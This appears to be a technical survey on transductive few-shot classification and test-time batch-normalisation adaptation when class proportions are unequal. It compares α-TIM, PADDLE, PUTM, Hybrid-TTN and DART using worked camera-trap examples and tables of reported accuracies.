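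The looser penalty guards against collapse when labels are scarce, about as well as a tuned λ does, and otherwise has little effect. The advice to keep TIM's marginal term is sound with one label per class, but results are mixed with five, and with ten TIM does better without the term.

Veilleux and colleagues suspect that the individual predictions benefit because the α-entropy gives more weight to confident predictions than to undecided ones, so the classifier learns less from its own guesses. Suppose a classifier with five species gives one photograph a 90% probability of deer and another 30%, with the rest split evenly among the other species. The Shannon entropy pushes up the confident photograph's deer score 2.8 times as hard as the undecided one's. With the α-entropy at α = 5, the ratio is 39.

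### Results on other batches

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also tested α-TIM on modern encoders, drawing class sizes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter a. Their main method, which treats all classes as equally likely but does not force the predicted class totals to be equal, beat α-TIM by 2.0 points at a = 2 and by 1.1 at a = 1. At a = 0.5, the most unequal setting, α-TIM led by 1.6 points. A variant that estimates the class proportions from the batch beat both methods at all three settings, scoring 61.8% to α-TIM's 59.6% at a = 0.5.

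The table compares α-TIM with TIM and the paper's inductive rule in five other conditions. The first two rows are averages over several encoders and one to sixteen labels per class, and the other rows are averages over one and four labels per class.

| Unlabelled examples | Inductive rule | TIM | α-TIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 (unequal classes) | 90.5% | 70.6% | 93.4% |
| DBpedia (equal or nearly equal classes) | 76.3% | 94.6% | 90.7% |
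| Half the classes absent | 57.0% | 40.1% | 60.1% |
| 100 in the whole task | 56.4% | 45.1% | 55.9% |
| 20 in the whole task | 57.8% | 24.1% | 56.7% |

On Flowers-102 and with half the classes absent, α-TIM recovers everything that TIM loses and gains about three points more. On DBpedia it loses 3.9 points, because the assumption of equal classes is correct there and a firm penalty helps. In the two smallest batches it avoids TIM's failure but scores slightly below an inductive classifier, which ignores the unlabelled examples. For a user with 20 photographs and many possible species, α-TIM is safer than TIM, and an inductive classifier is safer than both.

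Classification is harder when the list of possible classes is longer. *UNEM* (Zhou, Shakeri and colleagues, 2024) tests methods on 75 unlabelled images drawn from only five classes, without indicating which five. The scores below are for five labelled images per possible class.

| Dataset | Possible classes | Inductive baseline | TIM | α-TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 20 | 55.4% | 66.8% | 66.7% |
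| CUB (birds) | 50 | 58.6% | 68.1% | 74.3% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 160 | 29.7% | 29.3% | 43.8% |

α-TIM's advantage over TIM grows with the number of absent classes, which fits the formula. When only 5 of 160 classes are present in equal numbers, the true labelling has 32% of the maximum Shannon entropy but 80% of the maximum α-entropy at α = 2. However, the looser penalty does not make α-TIM a good general solution to missing classes. It classified fewer than half of the tiered-ImageNet images correctly. On CLIP features with four labels per class, it averaged 57.8% over eleven datasets, compared with 68.3% for Tip-Adapter, an inductive method for adapting CLIP.

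### Choosing α without knowing the proportions

α-TIM replaces one number that needs tuning with another. Veilleux and colleagues tuned α on labelled validation tasks made from other classes, with class sizes drawn at a = 1, and then tested at a = 2. The ecologist could do something similar with public photographs of other animals, but she would have to decide how unequal to make the classes, which is a guess about her own batch.

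That guess has a large effect on the result. When Veilleux and colleagues tuned α on balanced tasks, the best value was very close to 1, which made α-TIM almost the same as TIM. Tuning on a balanced benchmark therefore brings back the assumption of balanced classes that α-TIM was meant to relax.

They reply that a poor α does much less harm than a poor λ. In their plots, TIM's accuracy falls steeply away from the best λ, while α-TIM's declines more gently on either side of the best α. This is useful in practice because the best weight on class balance can vary widely. In a related family of clustering methods, Zhou and colleagues found that it differs by orders of magnitude between datasets. For one collection of car photographs, a published rule of thumb set the weight to 3,000 when the best value was around 5,500.

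Tian, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypes-oriented Transductive Few-shot Learning with Conditional Transport*, raise a different objection, that α-TIM's gains are not consistent across levels of imbalance. On mini-ImageNet with a larger encoder and five labels per class, α-TIM scored 84.8% on unequal classes, against 81.6% for TIM, but 82.4% on equal classes, against 85.9% for TIM. SimpleShot also scored 82.4% on equal classes, so α-TIM gained nothing there from the unlabelled images. Its accuracy fell as the batches became more balanced, whereas most transductive methods become more accurate.

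Veilleux and colleagues would answer that retuning α for balanced batches removes the loss, because the method then becomes TIM. This works only if the user knows that the batch is balanced. Veilleux and colleagues describe α-TIM as competitive on balanced tasks when tuned on random ones, which is hard to reconcile with a deficit of 3.5 points. Tuning also affects the 2026 scores for unequal and incomplete batches, because Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues report the better of a tuned and a default α in each condition. A user with one unlabelled batch cannot tell which α is better, and should expect somewhat lower scores.

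### Changing the target

A looser penalty still pulls predictions towards equal proportions, which can make a classifier predict rare classes too often. Godelaine, Dausort and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Spatial Structure for Transductive Few-Shot Classification of Whole-Slide Images*, classified small patches of microscope scans of tissue, where some tissue types cover most of a slide and others almost none. α-TIM was the best of the older methods they tried, but it tended to label too many patches as the rarest type.

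Their alternative, SlideTIM, keeps the ordinary KL penalty and replaces the uniform target u with an estimate π̂ of the slide's own proportions. The marginal entropy log K − KL(p̂‖u) becomes

−KL(p̂‖π̂) = H(p̂) + Σₖ p̂ₖ log π̂ₖ

π̂ is estimated by giving each unlabelled patch the class of its nearest prototype and counting the labels. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) similarly estimates the target class proportions for a version of TIM, but from a separate set of labelled examples. That is safe only if those examples have the same class proportions as the test batch.

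With sixteen labels per class, SlideTIM beat α-TIM by 3.2 points on macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that falls when a classifier misses members of a class or labels other patches as that class. This lead can't be attributed to the new target alone, because SlideTIM also encourages neighbouring patches to take the same label. A separate test with four labels per class shows that the target matters. With the neighbour term and a uniform target, accuracy was 58.4% and macro-F1 was 59.4%. Switching to the estimated target raised them to 78.4% and 69.6%.

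The count of predicted labels is biased, as it was for the ecologist, but it can be a much better target than equal shares. With a classifier that is right two-thirds of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, she would count about 27 deer, 18 boar, 13 foxes, 10 badgers and 7 lynxes. A method forced to match those totals could label at most 86% of the batch correctly, compared with 67% if it were forced to make five equal groups.

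The estimate can also rule out a class. Godelaine and colleagues give SlideTIM labelled patches of every tissue type in the slide and assume the pathologist has missed none. If one type had no labelled patch, its estimated share would be zero, and SlideTIM would never predict it.

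## Can the proportions be learned while the batch is classified?

SlideTIM counts the labels of a first, rough classification once and keeps that count as its target. But the final labels are usually better than the first ones, so a second count should come closer to the true proportions, and better proportions should improve the labels again. Several methods therefore repeat the count inside the classification. They start from the labelled prototypes and equal shares, and go through three steps:

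1. Assign each image i softly to the classes, weighting each class by its current share: qᵢₖ ∝ sₖ · exp(−½ ‖zᵢ − wₖ‖²).
2. Take the mean assignment as the new shares: sₖ = (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢₖ.
3. Recompute each prototype wₖ as the mean of its labelled images, which count fully, and the batch images, which count by qᵢₖ.

Without the second step, this loop is soft k-means. Without the third, it is expectation-maximisation on a fixed classifier, and any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global one. That guarantee no longer holds once the prototypes can move. Martin and colleagues prove only that their version of the loop approaches critical points, and there may be several.

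### How the loop corrects itself, and how it runs away

This example uses only the 35 deer and 2 lynxes from the camera-trap batch and keeps the prototypes fixed for simplicity. Suppose that with equal weights the classifier gives 25 deer a 1% chance of being a lynx and the other 10, photographed at dusk, a 60% chance, so it mislabels those 10. The table tracks the estimated number of lynxes when the lynx photographs are sharp and get a 99% chance of showing a lynx, and when they are blurred and get 90%.

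| Round | Lynxes sharp | Lynxes blurred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 3.0 | 0 |

With sharp photographs, the loop corrects itself. The classifier ends up giving the dusk deer a 12% chance of being lynxes and the real lynxes a 90% chance, so all 37 labels are right. With blurred photographs, the estimated number of lynxes reaches the true number in round four but keeps falling until every photograph is labeled as a deer.

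When the lynx share is small, each round multiplies it by the batch mean of the ratio of how well "lynx" fits a photograph to how well "deer" does. A photograph with a 90% chance of being a lynx at equal weights has a ratio of 9, and one with a 60% chance has a ratio of 1.5. In the blurred case the mean is (25/99 + 10 × 1.5 + 2 × 9)/37, or 0.90, so the share shrinks by a tenth each round. In the sharp case the mean is 5.8, so the share grows. A rare class survives only if its few members fit it much better than they fit the large class.

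The true proportions would also have made "deer" the more likely label for the two blurred lynxes, but they would have left each with a 34% chance of being a lynx. The loop reduces that chance to zero, so an ecologist who checks every photograph with more than a 10% chance of being a lynx would miss both, but would have found them with the true proportions.

Networks that train on their own pseudo-labels drift the same way. Akiba, Matsuo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained networks on a few labelled and many unlabelled pictures in ten classes of very unequal size. The standard method overestimated the largest class and underestimated the small ones. Adding a loss that pulls the predicted proportions towards those of the labelled set raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 points. This works because their labelled set has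 the same class proportions as the unlabelled one. The ecologist has the same number of labelled photographs of each species, so her support set gives no information about the proportions in her batch.

### PADDLE: a price for every label

Martin and colleagues derive the loop in their method, PADDLE, from the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Those bits include the labels. If 35 of 75 photographs show deer and 2 show lynxes, an efficient code uses 1.1 bits for each "deer" label and 5.2 for each "lynx" label. Labelling a photograph "lynx" instead of "deer" is worthwhile only if it shortens the description of the photograph itself by at least 4.1 bits, so the photograph must fit the lynx class at least 17.5 times as well as the deer class.

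PADDLE minimises

½ Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ ‖wₖ − zᵢ‖² + λ H(s)

while keeping the labelled images in their known classes. The first term is the k-means cost, and H(s) is the entropy of the class shares. TIM's loss contains the same quantity with the opposite sign, so TIM rewards an even spread over the classes and PADDLE charges for it. On the camera-trap batch, the label code takes 174 bits for five equal groups, 141 for the true labels and none if every photograph is a deer.

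The two signs do not make PADDLE a mirror image of TIM, because the k-means cost has its own bias towards equal classes, worth n times H(s) in a batch of n images. Martin and colleagues set λ = n so that their term cancels this bias exactly. What remains is clustering with class weights. The assignment step of the algorithm makes the role of λ plain:

qᵢₖ ∝ sₖ^(λ/n) · exp(−½ ‖zᵢ − wₖ‖²)

At λ = 0 the shares have no effect and all classes are weighted equally. At λ = n the method becomes the loop above, which Zhou and colleagues point out is ordinary expectation-maximisation for a mixture of clouds. EM-Dirichlet, a method for image-text models, runs the same loop but models each class differently.

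The penalty matters most when the list of possible classes is long. The table gives accuracies from Martin and colleagues' own runs with the ResNet-18 encoder, on batches of 75 images from only five classes. iNat contains photographs of many species.

| Dataset | Possible classes | Labels per class | Inductive baseline | α-TIM | PADDLE without penalty | PADDLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 20 | 5 | 54.1% | 63.5% | 49.6% | 63.2% |
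| mini-ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 65.8% | 71.7% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 160 | 5 | 29.1% | 38.7% | 28.3% | 45.8% |
| tiered-ImageNet | 160 | 20 | 39.5% | 48.4% | 39.5% | 72.0% |
| iNat | 227 | varies | 58.2% | 66.7% | 57.5% | 84.3% |

The loop shrinks the estimated proportions of the absent classes toward zero, as it should here. It needs good prototypes to do this, and its lead grows with the number of labels. With 20 possible classes and five labels per class, TIM beats it with 66.4%.

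PADDLE has no setting to tune, but it assumes that every class is a round cloud with a spread of 1, regardless of the scale of the feature vectors. The larger the numbers the encoder produces, the more the distances outweigh the class shares. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger encoder raised α-TIM from 66.7% to 71.5% on mini-ImageNet but left PADDLE at about 63%, which they attribute to its fixed λ. They learned the scale of the features, and a separate λ and temperature for each of ten rounds. With these 21 numbers, fitted on 1,000 labelled validation tasks, PADDLE's loop reached 66.4% with the small encoder and 71.6% with the large one.

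### PUTM: transport in two directions

PT-MAP's transport fixes both the row totals and the column totals of one matrix. PUTM, the method of Tian and colleagues, uses conditional transport, which has two matrices with one constraint each. In the forward matrix, each photograph's weights over the prototypes add up to 1, and the number of photographs assigned to each species is free. In the backward matrix, each prototype's weights over the photographs add up to 1, so all species have the same total.

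A small neural network scores how well a photograph and a prototype match, and PUTM computes both matrices from these scores. In every round of each task, PUTM trains this network to minimise a weighted sum of the two transport costs, with 20% of the weight on the forward cost and 80% on the backward cost. It then moves each prototype a tenth of the way to the mean computed from the forward matrix. The forward matrix also gives the final labels, and its column totals are the class proportions adapted to the task.

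Equal totals in the backward matrix are less harmful than PT-MAP's quota. The lynx prototype can send half a unit to each of the two lynxes while the deer prototype sends 1/35 to each deer, and no photograph has to change species. The constraint gives rare and common species equal weight when the network learns its scores. Using this matrix for the prototypes would still be a mistake, because it gave worse results than the forward matrix when Tian and colleagues tried it on 3,000 tasks with unequal classes.

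The table gives accuracy on mini-ImageNet with a larger encoder that also had self-supervised training. The unequal batches have a = 2.

| Method | One label, equal | One label, unequal | Five labels, equal | Five labels, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (inductive) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| PT-MAP | 82.5% | 63.2% | 88.6% | 69.3% |
| TIM | 77.6% | 70.9% | 88.0% | 83.2% |
| α-TIM | 71.5% | 70.9% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
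| PUTM | 81.4% | 73.8% | 88.1% | 85.7% |

PUTM comes within about a point of PT-MAP on equal classes and is the best of the five on unequal ones, so a user need not know beforehand which kind of batch to expect. It still loses 7.6 points with one label when the classes become unequal, so it probably keeps some preference for equal classes, which would fit the large weight on the backward cost. It also does not always beat α-TIM. With five labels, unequal classes and the same encoder trained only by ordinary classification, PUTM scores 84.6% and α-TIM 84.8%. Training a network for every task also takes a lot of computation, which Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues put at fifteen to twenty times that of TIM.

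### Adaptive manifold: labels that spread over a graph

The adaptive-manifold method of Lazarou and colleagues replaces the distance to a prototype with a route through the data. It links every prototype and every image to its nearest neighbours, 20 of them with one label per class and 10 with five. Each prototype then passes its label along the links. If Y holds the labels of the prototypes and W the strengths of the links, the scores are

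Z = Y (I − βW)⁻¹ = Y + βYW + β²YW² + …

A photograph's lynx score is the sum of the weights of all routes from the lynx prototype to that photograph. Each extra step multiplies a route's weight by β, which is 0.8 or 0.9. A photograph of a lynx at dusk can therefore get its label through another lynx photograph that looks more like the labelled one.

This calculation neither fixes nor estimates the class totals. The method turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the prototypes and the links over 1,000 gradient steps. It uses TIM's loss for balanced tasks and α-TIM's for unbalanced ones, so it only pulls the totals towards equality.

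Its gains come from the graph. With one label per class and batches with unequal class proportions, it beat α-TIM by 2.8 points on mini-ImageNet and by 4.2 on CUB, a set of bird photographs. With five labels per class, the lead was at most 0.4 points. On balanced mini-ImageNet tasks with one label per class, it beat TIM by 2.3 points. The graph does not help when most of the possible classes are missing. When Zhou and colleagues tested batches containing five of 50 bird species, with five labels each, the method scored 66.2%, against 74.3% for α-TIM and 71.2% for PADDLE.

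Zhu and Koniusz (2023) propose a related method, protoLP, in *Transductive Few-shot Learning with Prototype-based Label Propagation by Iterative Graph Refinement*. It builds its links through the prototypes, and its formulas have no uniform prior, but the paper offers optimal transport as an alternative for the assignment step. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested a faithful copy of the original code, which has a transport weight among its settings. This version scored 62.8% on the unbalanced Flowers-102 collection, below even PT-MAP. The code probably imposes the quota that the formulas leave out.

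### Equal weights or estimated ones?

The clearest test of learned proportions compares two otherwise identical versions of the method of Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues. The default gives the classes equal weights, while the variant estimates their proportions in each pass as the mean assignment. In the table, the two scores for equal classes and the default's score at a = 0.5 were calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

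| Unlabelled examples | Equal weights | Estimated proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per class on average, equal classes | 63.6% | 62.0% |
| 20 per class on average, a = 0.5 | 58.0% | 61.8% |
| 20 per class present, half the classes absent | 58.1% | 61.9% |
| 100 in the whole task | 58.2% | 56.3% |
| 20 in the whole task | 58.8% | 56.8% |

The default loses 5.6 points when the classes go from equal to a = 0.5, while the variant loses only 0.2. When the classes are equal, however, the variant scores 1.6 points below the default. With 20 examples in the whole task, the variant scores a point below the paper's inductive rule, so the user would do better to ignore the unlabelled examples.

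Small batches contain too little data to estimate many shares reliably. In a task with 100 classes and 20 examples, most of the classes present have a single example. Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing a fox and a 40% chance of showing a badger, and nothing else in the batch looks like either. The mean assignment then gives fox and badger shares in the ratio 60 to 40. Each further round multiplies the current ratio by the same 60-to-40 evidence, so the ratio becomes 69 to 31, then 77 to 23, and about 99 to 1 after a dozen rounds, even though the loop has no new evidence. In a batch with many foxes and badgers, errors on individual photographs largely cancel out, and the estimate improves.

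This is a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights have no variance, because they do not depend on the batch, but their bias is as large in a batch of 10,000 as in a batch of 75. They always misstate the ratio of deer to lynxes by a factor of 17.5. Estimated shares have less bias but more variance, which shrinks as the batch grows. Akiba and colleagues warn that small batches of unlabelled images do not allow an accurate estimate. During training, they vary their target proportions at random from step to step, by as much as a batch of that size would vary by chance, so that the network does not fit one noisy set.

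With about 20 examples per class, estimating the proportions lowers the scores above by 1.6 points when the classes are equal and raises them by 3.8 points when they are unequal (a = 0.5). As a rough rule, if these were the only two possibilities, estimating would raise the average score whenever the chance of unequal classes exceeded about 30%.

PADDLE also estimates the proportions, but it came last or nearly last in this comparison. On complete test sets its accuracy averaged 51.7% with one label per class and 70.8% with sixteen, both below the plain prototype rule. One reason is that Martin and colleagues designed it for batches that contain only a few of many possible classes. They say it would not be the best choice when most of the possible classes are present, and here all of them were. If a hundred classes have similar sizes, any class that the first round happens to favour gets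 a larger weight in the second.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because PADDLE also scored below the inductive rule when half the classes were absent (54.6% against 57.0%). PADDLE's fixed spread of 1 may explain the rest. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, so no squared distance can exceed 4. If PADDLE works on these vectors without rescaling them, a photograph can fit one class at most e², or about 7.4, times as well as another, which is too little to outweigh class shares of 35 to 2. The researchers tuned a temperature for soft k-means, which has the same effect as rescaling, but for PADDLE they tuned only λ.

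A smaller λ is a compromise between equal and estimated weights. At λ = n/2, each class is weighted by the square root of its estimated share. The square root of a small share is much larger than the share itself, so no class's share can shrink to zero. For the two blurred lynxes, this loop settles at an estimate of 5.6 lynxes, almost three times the true number. It still labels all 37 photographs correctly, because it gives the dusk deer a 39% chance of being lynxes and the real lynxes a 79% chance.

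## Why do unequal class sizes disturb batch normalisation?

The few-shot methods described so far keep the encoder fixed and work on its feature vectors, whereas test-time adaptation often changes the network itself. The way that takes the least computation is to recompute the means and variances used by the network's batch-normalisation layers on the test batch. This step doesn't use class sizes, but an extreme mix of classes in the batch can reduce a good network's accuracy from 95% to 20%.

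### What the layer does to a feature

A convolutional network, the standard type of image network before transformers, turns a photograph into many channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern appears, such as an edge in an early layer or an antler in a late one. A batch-normalisation layer puts each channel on a common scale. If h is a value in the channel, the output is

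y = γ (h − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers that the network learns in training. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch. The network also keeps a running average of them and applies these stored values in ordinary use, so its output for one photograph does not depend on the others.

Test-time batch normalisation replaces the stored μ and σ with those of the test batch. Suppose a channel has a value of about 10 for deer and about 0 for the other four species, with a standard deviation of 1 within each species. If the training classes are equal in size, the channel's mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 4.12. Leaving out γ and β, a typical deer gets (10 − 2)/4.12, or 1.94, and a typical animal of another species gets −0.49. Suppose later layers treat values above the midpoint between these, 0.73, as a sign of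 a deer.

If blur halves every value in the channel, the typical deer falls to 5. Normalising with the stored statistics turns this into 0.73, so half of the deer fall below the cut-off. But a blurred batch with equal classes has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.06, and normalising with these returns the typical deer to 1.94. Normalising with the batch's own statistics cancels any change that multiplies the whole channel by a constant or adds a constant to it.

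The gain from using the test batch's statistics is still large when the damage to the images is less regular. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, trained a 26-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur, fog and other damage added at five levels. On batches of 500 images from all ten classes, accuracy at the heaviest level was 53.1% with the stored statistics and 78.3% with the batch's statistics.

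### How a common class loses its own features

With sharp photographs and unequal classes, the same channel behaves very differently.

| Batch | Mean | Standard deviation | Typical deer after normalisation | Deer below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal species | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.94 | almost none |
| Camera-trap batch (35 deer of 75) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| Only deer | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 77% |

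Having more deer in the batch raises the mean, and the layer subtracts that rise just as it would subtract the effect of a new camera. In the batch of deer alone, the typical deer ends up at zero and the channel carries almost no information about the species. The batch contains no information to distinguish the two causes, because a camera that raised every value in the channel could produce the same mean.

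When Vianna and colleagues gave their network batches of undamaged pictures from a single class, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 19.9%. Most of the loss was in the class that filled the batch, while rare or absent classes lost little and sometimes gained. They suggest that a well-trained network gathers each class into a tight cluster in its late layers, and that these clusters lie in roughly perpendicular directions. If a batch contains only deer, subtracting its mean pulls the deer back along their own direction, possibly across the decision boundary, but barely moves the other classes.

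Normalising with the test batch's own statistics is harmless when the batch has the same class proportions as the training data, even if those proportions are unequal. In one test, a network learned to detect fatty liver from ultrasound images, 84% of which showed the disease. On new images from the same hospital with the same proportions, using batch statistics changed accuracy from 82.3% to 83.1%. On a batch split equally between healthy and diseased livers, it lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 67.2%, and on a batch of only healthy livers, from 51.6% to 21.9%.

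The problem also occurs outside artificial batches. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, Paul (2026) trained three networks on one collection of leaf photographs and tested them on another, for six pairs of collections. Using batch statistics lowered the macro-F1 score of the largest network, ResNet50, in all six pairs, by 0.119 on average, although the collections differed in background and lighting, where batch statistics should have helped. EfficientNet-B0 lost 0.060 on average and MobileNetV2 gained 0.013. The loss tended to be larger where the class proportions of the two collections differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.62 over 18 results. Because those results come from only six pairs, they are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests would be.

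Paul also concludes that deeper networks are affected more, counting about 53 normalisation layers in ResNet50, 30 in EfficientNet-B0 and 26 in MobileNetV2. But the standard versions of the two smaller networks have about 50 each, so the number of layers can't explain the difference.

### Hybrid-TTN: adapting only some channels

Within a single network, using batch statistics does more harm in the later layers. When Vianna and colleagues applied them only up to a chosen layer, accuracy on unequal batches fell slowly as that layer moved deeper, then steeply towards the last layers. Stopping between the eighth and fifteenth layer kept much of the benefit on damaged pictures and avoided most of the harm. Early channels respond to edges and textures, which occur in every class, whereas late channels tend to respond to particular classes.

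Their method, Hybrid-TTN, therefore lets some channels adapt and keeps the stored statistics for the rest. It begins after training, while the labelled training images are still at hand. For each class, the researchers pass images of that class alone through the network and record each channel's mean μ꜀ and standard deviation σ꜀. The channel's sensitivity to the class is the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves, one with the stored statistics and one with the class's own:

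score = (μ − μ꜀)² + (σ − σ꜀)²

The deer channel scores 8² + 3.1², or about 74, for deer and 2² + 3.1², or about 14, for every other species. An edge channel with the same values for every species scores zero for all of them.

When a test batch arrives, the method goes through the layers in order:

1. It averages each channel's scores over the classes, weighting them by an assumed set of class proportions, at first equal ones.
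2. It ranks the channels in the layer. The most sensitive ones keep their stored statistics and the others take those of the batch. The share that keeps stored statistics rises in a straight line from 0% in the first normalisation layer to 100% in the last.
3. After the last layer it counts the predicted labels, then repeats the whole pass with those counts as the class proportions.

The second pass changes which channels the method protects. With equal weights, the deer channel and a similar lynx channel both score about 26. If the first pass labels 90% of the batch as deer and splits the rest evenly among the other classes, the deer channel's score rises to 68 and the lynx channel's falls to 15, so the method protects the channel that the deer would distort. A biased count does less harm here than it would as a target for the predictions, because it only affects the ranking of channels.

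The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures, with equal numbers from each class present in the batch.

| Classes in the batch | Undamaged: stored | Undamaged: batch | Undamaged: Hybrid-TTN | Heavy damage: stored | Heavy damage: batch | Heavy damage: Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 19.9% | 87.0% | 59.2% | 17.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 62.8% | 91.9% | 55.4% | 51.9% | 72.3% |
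| 5 | 94.9% | 79.7% | 92.7% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| 10 | 93.5% | 91.9% | 92.5% | 53.1% | 78.3% | 76.2% |

Hybrid-TTN scores about two points lower than plain batch statistics when all ten classes are present and the damage is heavy, but between 10 and 46 points higher when classes are missing. On undamaged pictures, leaving the network unchanged is always best.

Most of the protection comes from the depth rule, which sets the share of stored channels in each layer. On undamaged single-class batches, plain batch statistics lower accuracy by 75.1 points. Keeping the same share of stored channels in each layer but choosing them at random reduces the loss to 21.9 points. Choosing them by sensitivity with equal weights reduces it to 14.1, and the second pass reduces it to 8.0, compared with 7.8 when the true proportions are used. Under heavy damage, the true proportions help more, raising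 accuracy from 63.0% to 67.3%, because the first-pass labels are less reliable.

Hybrid-TTN is less safe on ImageNet-C, which is larger and has 1,000 classes. On undamaged pictures from a single class, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.4% with Hybrid-TTN and to 0.8% with plain batch statistics. On heavily damaged pictures with ten classes in the batch, accuracy was 18.6% with Hybrid-TTN, 18.0% with batch statistics and 13.0% with stored statistics.

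The medical test used the fatty-liver network on images from another institution. The network was trained on 7,529 images from seven devices and tested on 550 images from an eighth. Fatty liver appeared in 84% of the training images and 69% of the test images.

| Images from the new institution | Stored | Batch | Hybrid-TTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected, 69% fatty | 76.5% | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| As collected, with heavy added noise | 60.4% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
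| Half fatty, half healthy | 65.8% | 72.2% | 74.0% |
| Only healthy | 34.6% | 22.7% | 63.6% |
| Only fatty | 96.6% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

On the real data, plain batch statistics did best. The change in class proportions, from 84% to 69%, is mild, and the new device evidently mattered more. Hybrid-TTN did better when noise was added or the mixtures were artificial. Its advantage was largest on healthy livers, where the original network's tendency to predict disease does the most harm. That tendency helps on a batch of fatty livers, where both forms of adaptation score more than 20 points below the original network.

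Vianna and colleagues also ranked six options over all their mixtures and damage levels. Hybrid-TTN came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the network without any adaptation came second on CIFAR-10 and tied for second on ImageNet. Someone who expects neither damage nor a new device has little reason to adapt the batch normalisation layers.

Hybrid-TTN avoids the distorted mean in sensitive channels by not computing it. *pFedBBN* (2025) instead proposes computing separate statistics for each pseudo-labelled class and averaging them with equal weight. In the deer channel, the class mean is 10 for deer and 0 for each of the other four species, so the average is 2 however many deer the batch contains. For a class missing from the current batch, the method uses a running estimate from earlier batches. This works as long as the pseudo-labels are good. If a distorted network labels a batch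 of deer as a mix of all five species, each species' mean moves towards 10, and so does the average.

### DART: correcting the predictions afterwards

Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, use batch statistics everywhere and repair the resulting predictions. Their method, DART, relies on the fact that the mistakes follow a pattern, which they derive from a small model. Four classes sit at the corners of a rectangle, at (±d, ±βd) with β above 1, and each is a round cloud with spread σ. The classifier simply checks the signs of the two coordinates. Normalisation subtracts the batch mean. If the class at (d, βd) has the share p, the opposite class has ½ − p and the other two have a quarter each, the centre of the common class moves to

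(3/2 − 2p) · (d, βd)

At p = 25% it stays where it was, and at p = 45% it moves to 60% of its original distance from the boundaries. With d = 2σ and β = 2, the chance that the classifier mistakes a member of the common class for one of the nearest class rises from 2.3% to 11%. The chance of the opposite mistake is about 0.3%, and members of the common class are assigned to the next-nearest class only 0.7% of the time.

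Real images behave similarly. On CIFAR-10-C with unequal classes, the common classes lose the most predictions, mainly to classes that look like them, such as aeroplanes to ships and cats to dogs. The pattern depends on the mix of classes but is much the same for noise, blur and snow, so engineers can learn it in advance from clean training images. The confusion-matrix estimator cannot replace this approach because it needs one fixed table of error rates, and these rates change with the batch.

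The average prediction, which earlier methods used to detect the class mix, can be misleading. Jang and Chung measured its distance from equal proportions as one class took over the batch. The distance grew at first, then shrank under the most severe shifts, even though accuracy kept falling. This can happen when every deer has a value of zero in the deer channel. The network then has no clear evidence for any species, so each prediction is nearly even, and so is their average. A balanced batch with confident predictions also has a nearly even average.

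DART therefore adds a second signal, the prediction deviation, which measures how far the individual predictions are from an even split:

d_B = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ log pᵢₖ

Each prediction can be scored by averaging the negative log of its class probabilities. With five classes, a prediction of 96% for one species and 1% for each of the others scores 3.7, and an even split scores 1.6. If the scores in a batch are low and the batch's average prediction is spread evenly across the classes, one class probably dominates the batch.

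A small neural network takes both signals and returns a K × K matrix W and a vector b. DART replaces the raw scores l of each image with lW + b. The vector alone would resemble the correction for known proportions, which adds log(πₖ/ρₖ) to each class's score. The matrix can also move score from one class to another, for instance from ship back to aeroplane. Jang and Chung train this small network before deployment on labelled training images, in batches with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A penalty keeps W close to the identity matrix and b close to zero on balanced batches. Training takes about seven minutes for CIFAR-10.

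The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the heaviest damage when one class has a growing share of each part of the test stream.

| Share of the most common class | Stored | Batch | Batch with DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (equal classes) | 71.6% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 36% | 71.7% | 77.1% | 83.3% |
| 69% | 71.7% | 50.0% | 76.2% |
| 85% | 71.6% | 34.6% | 78.2% |
| 99.8% | 71.7% | 20.3% | 82.4% |

DART does better when one class has 99.8% of the images than when it has 69% or 85%, perhaps because nearly every image then needs the same label. It lost no accuracy when the classes were equal in size. On a long-tailed version, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, it raised accuracy from 67.0% to 85.1%. Without the prediction deviation, it reached 81.9% on the long-tailed version and lost 3.4 points on equal classes.

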